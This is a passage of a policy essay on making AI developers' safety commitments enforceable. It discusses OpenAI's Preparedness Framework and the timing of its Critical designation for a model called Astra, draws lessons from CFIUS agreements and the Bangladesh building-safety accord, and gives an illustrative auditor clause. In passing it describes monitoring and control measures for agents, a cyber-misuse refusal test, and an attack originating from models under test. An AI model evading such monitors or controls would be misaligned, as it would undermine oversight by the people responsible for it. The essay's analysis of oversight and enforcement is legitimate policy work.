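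OpenAI has a reasonable defence based on the framework's wording. It wrote that it "expect[ed]" to update the framework, which is a forecast rather than a promise. The framework also doesn't require OpenAI to specify Critical safeguards in any particular document. OpenAI could argue that it specified them in its August announcement, which required isolated test environments, network controls and monitoring of all Astra's work with tools. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. Safeguards written in early 2025 might also have missed what the company learned from the Hugging Face attack.

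The order of events is still a problem. A standard written in advance can lead to the answer that a model isn't ready. OpenAI wrote this one while it was preparing to release the model it would judge. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a test of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement. But the framework calls for an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, and the announcement gives no pass mark for this test, so a reader can't tell whether 91.5% was enough or simply what the model scored. (Astra also had other protections, so the remaining 8.5% didn't all lead to harmful answers.)

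The duty to halt also depends on when OpenAI formally designates a model as Critical. In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule that level out. In August, it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra and applied its strictest security rules, but it made the formal designation only 25 days later, when it believed the safeguards were good enough. The designation therefore never triggered the duty to halt. Nothing public shows that OpenAI waited in order to avoid a halt, and it was also running more tests. A better rule would require a halt as soon as the company can't rule out Critical.

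### The rewrite OpenAI announced

Axios reported in August that OpenAI was already writing a new version of the framework. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published it.

On 29 September, OpenAI issued guidelines for reinforcement learning, which include tamper-proof records of what agents do. They don't cover the use of models inside the company or by customers. OpenAI wrote then that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In its statement of 18 November, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. IT之家 reports that the company has a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

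The measures that OpenAI has described only in a blog post may well be stricter in practice than its Preparedness Framework, but they are easier to drop. A change to the framework has to go through the Safety Advisory Group, and readers can compare the new version with the old one. OpenAI could abandon a measure described only in the post without editing any policy, and outsiders might notice only when something went wrong. OpenAI would still have to avoid misleading people who had read the post.

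OpenAI's latest proposal would move part of the decision outside the company. According to InfoCom, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared industry standards that limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to cross a set level of ability. Under this rule, OpenAI would have needed its Critical safeguards before Astra reached that level, and it would have known that its rivals faced the same test.

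The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. It also relies partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its scores but calculated them with internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

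## Drafting a commitment that holds

Someone drafting a new commitment can avoid the gaps in OpenAI's proposal by settling seven points before anyone signs.

### A drafting procedure

1. Name the parties. The company that trains and releases the models should sign under its full legal name. California's memorandum binds only OpenAI's nonprofit, so the attorney general has to reach the business through its owner. Write down what the counterparty gives in return, and attach the board resolution that authorises the signature.
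2. State a measurable act and what triggers it. The best trigger is an event with a date, such as the first use of a model outside the team testing it. If the trigger is a dangerous capability, the duty should begin when the company can't rule that capability out, because the company controls the date of any formal designation.
3. Give the checking to someone the company doesn't control. The company shouldn't be able to choose the checker alone, dismiss them, or edit their findings.
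4. Require notice before any change, and say whose consent it needs. Give the number of days, and state what silence means. If the change needs consent, silence should block it. If it needs only the absence of an objection, silence may let it through.
5. Choose a forum that can act before a release. Arbitration is often faster than a court but usually private, so a drafter who chooses it should require the parties to publish the result.
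6. Fix a remedy that costs more than the breach is worth.
7. Set a review date, and keep the old text in force until the parties agree on a new one.

### The test for foreign-investment agreements

The US government has long written such terms for foreign investors. The law lets CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, set conditions only if other laws don't deal adequately with a security risk and the conditions would resolve it. The conditions must also be reasonably calculated to be effective and to allow verification, monitoring and enforcement. Connor Martin used this test in a Council on Foreign Relations article to criticise the Accord after the companies had signed it, but the test is more useful before signing.

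Suppose a developer promises that only 50 named employees will have access to its model weights. That could protect the weights from a careless insider, but not from a foreign intelligence service that has stolen one of the 50 passwords. An inspector can verify the promise from access logs, and can monitor it if the contract lets them read those logs at any time. The promise is enforceable only if the counterparty has a remedy when a fifty-first person gets access.

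CFIUS relies heavily on people inside the company. An agreement may require a security officer, a security director on the board, or a board observer, and the government sometimes has to approve the appointment. CFIUS expects these people to be available to meet officials without anyone else from the company present. It can also use outside monitors and auditors. The Treasury and at least one other agency oversee each agreement through regular reports, site visits and investigations.

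According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions at the end of 2025. Its agencies made 40 site visits that year, enough to cover at most about one in six. MLex (2026) reports 79 visits in 2024, but that year was unusual, and the other four years averaged 39. If a contract set a minimum number of inspections, the number carried out would depend less on who is in office.

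The phone company T-Mobile paid the best-known penalty, $60 million in 2024, for breaching a security agreement it had signed in 2018 in connection with its merger with Sprint. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and had reported some incidents late. The agreement allowed CFIUS to penalise T-Mobile, but it didn't prevent the breach, and the penalty came three years later.

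Another case from 2024 is closer to the disputes over AI companies' boards. A company's majority shareholders removed all its independent directors, which left the post of security director vacant and the board's government security committee defunct. CFIUS treated this as a breach because nobody could do the work the agreement required, and the company paid $8.5 million. A drafter relying on a safety committee should likewise make the company promise that the committee will have members, staff and information, because a promise of "authority" alone doesn't require the company to appoint anyone.

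### A binding accord in the clothing industry

Companies can also make a voluntary agreement binding when no government is a party to it. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Clothing brands and trade unions then signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which more than 200 brands eventually joined. The brands had to let independent engineers inspect their suppliers' factories and publish the results, and had to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. If the unions thought a brand had violated the agreement, they could take it to binding arbitration.

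Over the first five years, engineers inspected more than 1,600 factories, and the owners fixed over four-fifths of the hazards they found, though many missed their deadlines. The unions took two brands to arbitration, and both settled, one for $2.3 million in 2018.

The White House Accord also recommends independent inspection, but it gives nobody the role that the unions had. The comparison is limited because AI testers have few standards as settled as those an engineer uses to check whether a fire door opens.

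### Rewriting the Accord's sentence on auditors

According to the text reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026), the Accord's third layer is for each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" that checks whether the controls are "operating as intended". The signatories say only that they "believe" each company "should" do this.

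The following version is only an illustration and assumes an agreement between an invented company, Example AI, Inc., and a US state that buys AI services.

> (1) By 31 March 2027, Example AI, Inc. must give an auditor whom the State appoints the access listed in Schedule A. Example AI may reject one candidate, with written reasons. It must pay the auditor's fees to the State, which must pay the auditor. (2) Before anyone outside the test team uses a new model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the auditor must test each safeguard in Schedule B against the pass mark given there. (3) The auditor must send its full report to the State and Example AI on the same day. Example AI must publish it within 30 days, and may remove only details that would help someone attack a computer system or build a weapon. (4) Example AI must not let anyone outside the test team use the model until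 the auditor certifies that every safeguard passed. If the auditor has not decided within 45 days of receiving access, either party may ask the court to decide. (5) Example AI must give 30 days' written notice of any change it proposes to this agreement or its schedules. No change takes effect without the State's written consent, which the State must publish with its reasons. (6) The Superior Court in the state capital will hear disputes, and the State may ask it for an injunction. If Example AI breaches clause 4, it must withdraw the model within 24 hours, and the State may stop buying from it until the auditor certifies the model. (7) In return, the State must keep Example AI on its list of approved suppliers, subject to clause 6. The parties must review the schedules every six months. This agreement ends on 31 March 2030 unless they extend it.

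| In the Accord | In the illustration | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Believe" and "should" | "Shall", with a date | Anyone can tell whether the company is late |
| "Partner with" an auditor | The State appoints and pays | The company can't choose a lenient auditor or stop its fees |
| Controls work "as intended" | Each safeguard meets a written pass mark | The company can't pass by intending little |
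| No fixed moment for the audit | Before use outside the test team | The audit covers internal use as well as public release |
| Reports go to the company's board | The State gets the full report, and the public an edited one | Executives can't bury a bad result |
| No rule on changes | Notice and published consent | Neither side can quietly weaken the schedules |
| No court, remedy or exchange | A named court, a halt, and a place on the supplier list | The promise has consideration, and breaking it has a cost |

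The rule on appointments borrows from nuclear inspections, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency proposes its own inspectors, though a country can object to them. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) describes these inspections as the basis for embedding outside experts in AI companies. Sending the report outside the company follows a suggestion from Congressman Ro Khanna. He wants auditors to report to a federal agency rather than the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*.

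The clause still has weaknesses. A model can pass every test in Schedule B and still be dangerous in a way nobody thought to test. The threshold for computing power would miss a smaller model made dangerous by clever training. The State is also a customer and might accept weaker safeguards to get a better product sooner, so the clause requires it to publish its reasons.

### How large a remedy has to be

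For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about 13 minutes of revenue. A fine of 3%, the usual ceiling under the EU's AI Act, would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. These comparisons are rough because the revenue figures that circulate for AI companies are often run rates, which are unaudited and project a recent month's sales over a full year. A clause that sets a fine as a share of revenue should therefore refer to the audited accounts for a named year. If sales have doubled since then, the fine will be half what it would be under the run rate.

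A fine deters a calculating company only if the amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain from the breach. If a new model would raise that developer's revenue by 10%, releasing it a month early would bring in about $333 million. If the company thought it had a one-in-four chance of being fined, the fine would have to exceed $1.33 billion to deter it, which is more than 3% of its annual revenue. The profit on those sales would be smaller, so a smaller fine might be enough. T-Mobile's $60 million penalty equaled about six and a half hours of its 2024 revenue.

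A private contract can't simply copy the EU's percentage-based fine. American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss. English courts are more flexible but still reject a sum far out of proportion to the interest it protects. Large fines therefore usually need a statute. A contract can more safely suspend a benefit, such as the place on the supplier list in the illustration.

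A company may fear a halt to its release more than a fine it can budget for, because it loses revenue every day until it fixes the problem. A halt also keeps the public from being exposed to the model in the meantime. CFIUS has comparable powers after some breaches. It can reopen its review of the deal and impose new conditions, or ask a court for an injunction.

An auditor who halts a release by mistake could keep a useful model from hospitals or security staff for weeks, so the company needs a quick appeal. Halting public release alone would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which came from models under test. For the most dangerous models, the agreement should therefore let the auditor stop tests too. Financial penalties should cover breaches that a halt can't undo, such as hiding a test result.

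### Will firm terms go out of date?

Model capabilities change within months, so a test that is demanding today may soon be trivial. Foreign-investment agreements also become outdated, but more slowly. Colin Costello, a lawyer who used to represent the intelligence agencies at CFIUS, told MLex about "zombie" agreements whose original risk has disappeared or now falls under other rules. His firm, Freshfields, cites newer Justice Department rules on selling or transferring Americans' sensitive data abroad, which cover risks that CFIUS once had to handle deal by deal.

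Many CFIUS agreements let the parties amend or end them when circumstances change. In 2025, CFIUS materially modified four and terminated 23. An AI commitment can keep its lasting duties separate from details that will become outdated. The duty to pass an independent test belongs in the main text, with the tests and pass marks in a schedule that is reviewed frequently.

A loosely written exception for changed circumstances would in effect restore the competitor clause, since a rival releases something new almost every month. The agreement should list which changes qualify, require the company to prove that one has happened, and keep the old term in force until the counterparty agrees.

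### Will companies promise less?

Lawyers have good reason to remove a sentence that could lose their client a lawsuit. OpenAI similarly put fewer firm duties in its legally binding framework than in its older policy. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026) notes that in seven foreign-investment cases in 2025, the parties abandoned their deal after CFIUS either found no conditions that would resolve the risk or proposed conditions that the parties rejected.

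The most serious objection to enforceable commitments is that developers may refuse to sign them, and better drafting can't fully answer it. An AI developer that refuses to sign a voluntary commitment can usually carry on as before, whereas a foreign investor that refuses to sign may lose its deal.

A counterparty can offer something the developer wants, such as government contracts or access to classified threat information, and ask for binding duties on matters within the company's control. For example, a developer can safely promise to run a test, report the result within five days and wait for a reply. If asked to guarantee that a model will never cause harm, it would probably refuse or add many exceptions, because it can't honestly make that guarantee. Ambitious goals can stay in a voluntary policy, as long as the company labels them clearly and deception law applies to what it says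 about them.

A narrow but binding promise can be more useful than a broad one the company can drop. An evaluator deciding whether to hire staff needs to know that it will get access in March, and a pledge to "empower" outside research doesn't guarantee that.

### Promises between rivals

A developer may refuse to pause because its rivals would carry on. A conditional commitment addresses this by binding each company only if enough others are bound too. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) examines a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this proposal, if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its work. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too, and everyone resumes only after meeting certain safety thresholds.

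In the weakest version of a pausing scheme, the companies promise nothing and pause only under public pressure. In a stronger version, they sign a contract, pay a third party to run the tests, and agree to notify each other and pause after a failure. This improves on the competitor clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies because an outsider runs the tests that determine whether the companies must pause or may proceed. The scheme could still fail if one important developer stays out.

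The stronger version also carries more legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint pause could count as an agreement to limit output or slow innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The law firm says existing exemptions, such as the one for joint research, offer only partial protection. Safety isn't an automatic defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and refused to consider the argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

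OpenAI's Chris Lehane sees no need for the antitrust waiver that Dario Amodei requested, at least for OpenAI's safety talks with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the two together could protect them from smaller competitors.

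Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that other current and former officials doubt that the companies need an exemption. They have a good case for exchanges about security flaws, because a 2014 federal policy statement already treats properly designed sharing of technical threat information as unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

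The safest design is for each developer to make its own agreement with a government, as Example AI does in the illustration. Rivals can accept similar terms without discussing prices, customers or launch dates with each other. A contract that takes effect only when rivals sign too is attractive to a cautious company, but it is riskier under antitrust law because a court may see the contracts as one agreement among competitors, with the government as intermediary.

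Developers that want a joint pause could describe it to the Justice Department in advance and ask whether it would bring an antitrust suit. A favourable answer would state only the department's present intentions and wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a lawsuit is challenging alleged coordination among leading developers to slow progress. Congress would have to pass an exemption or impose the pause itself to remove the risk of such suits.
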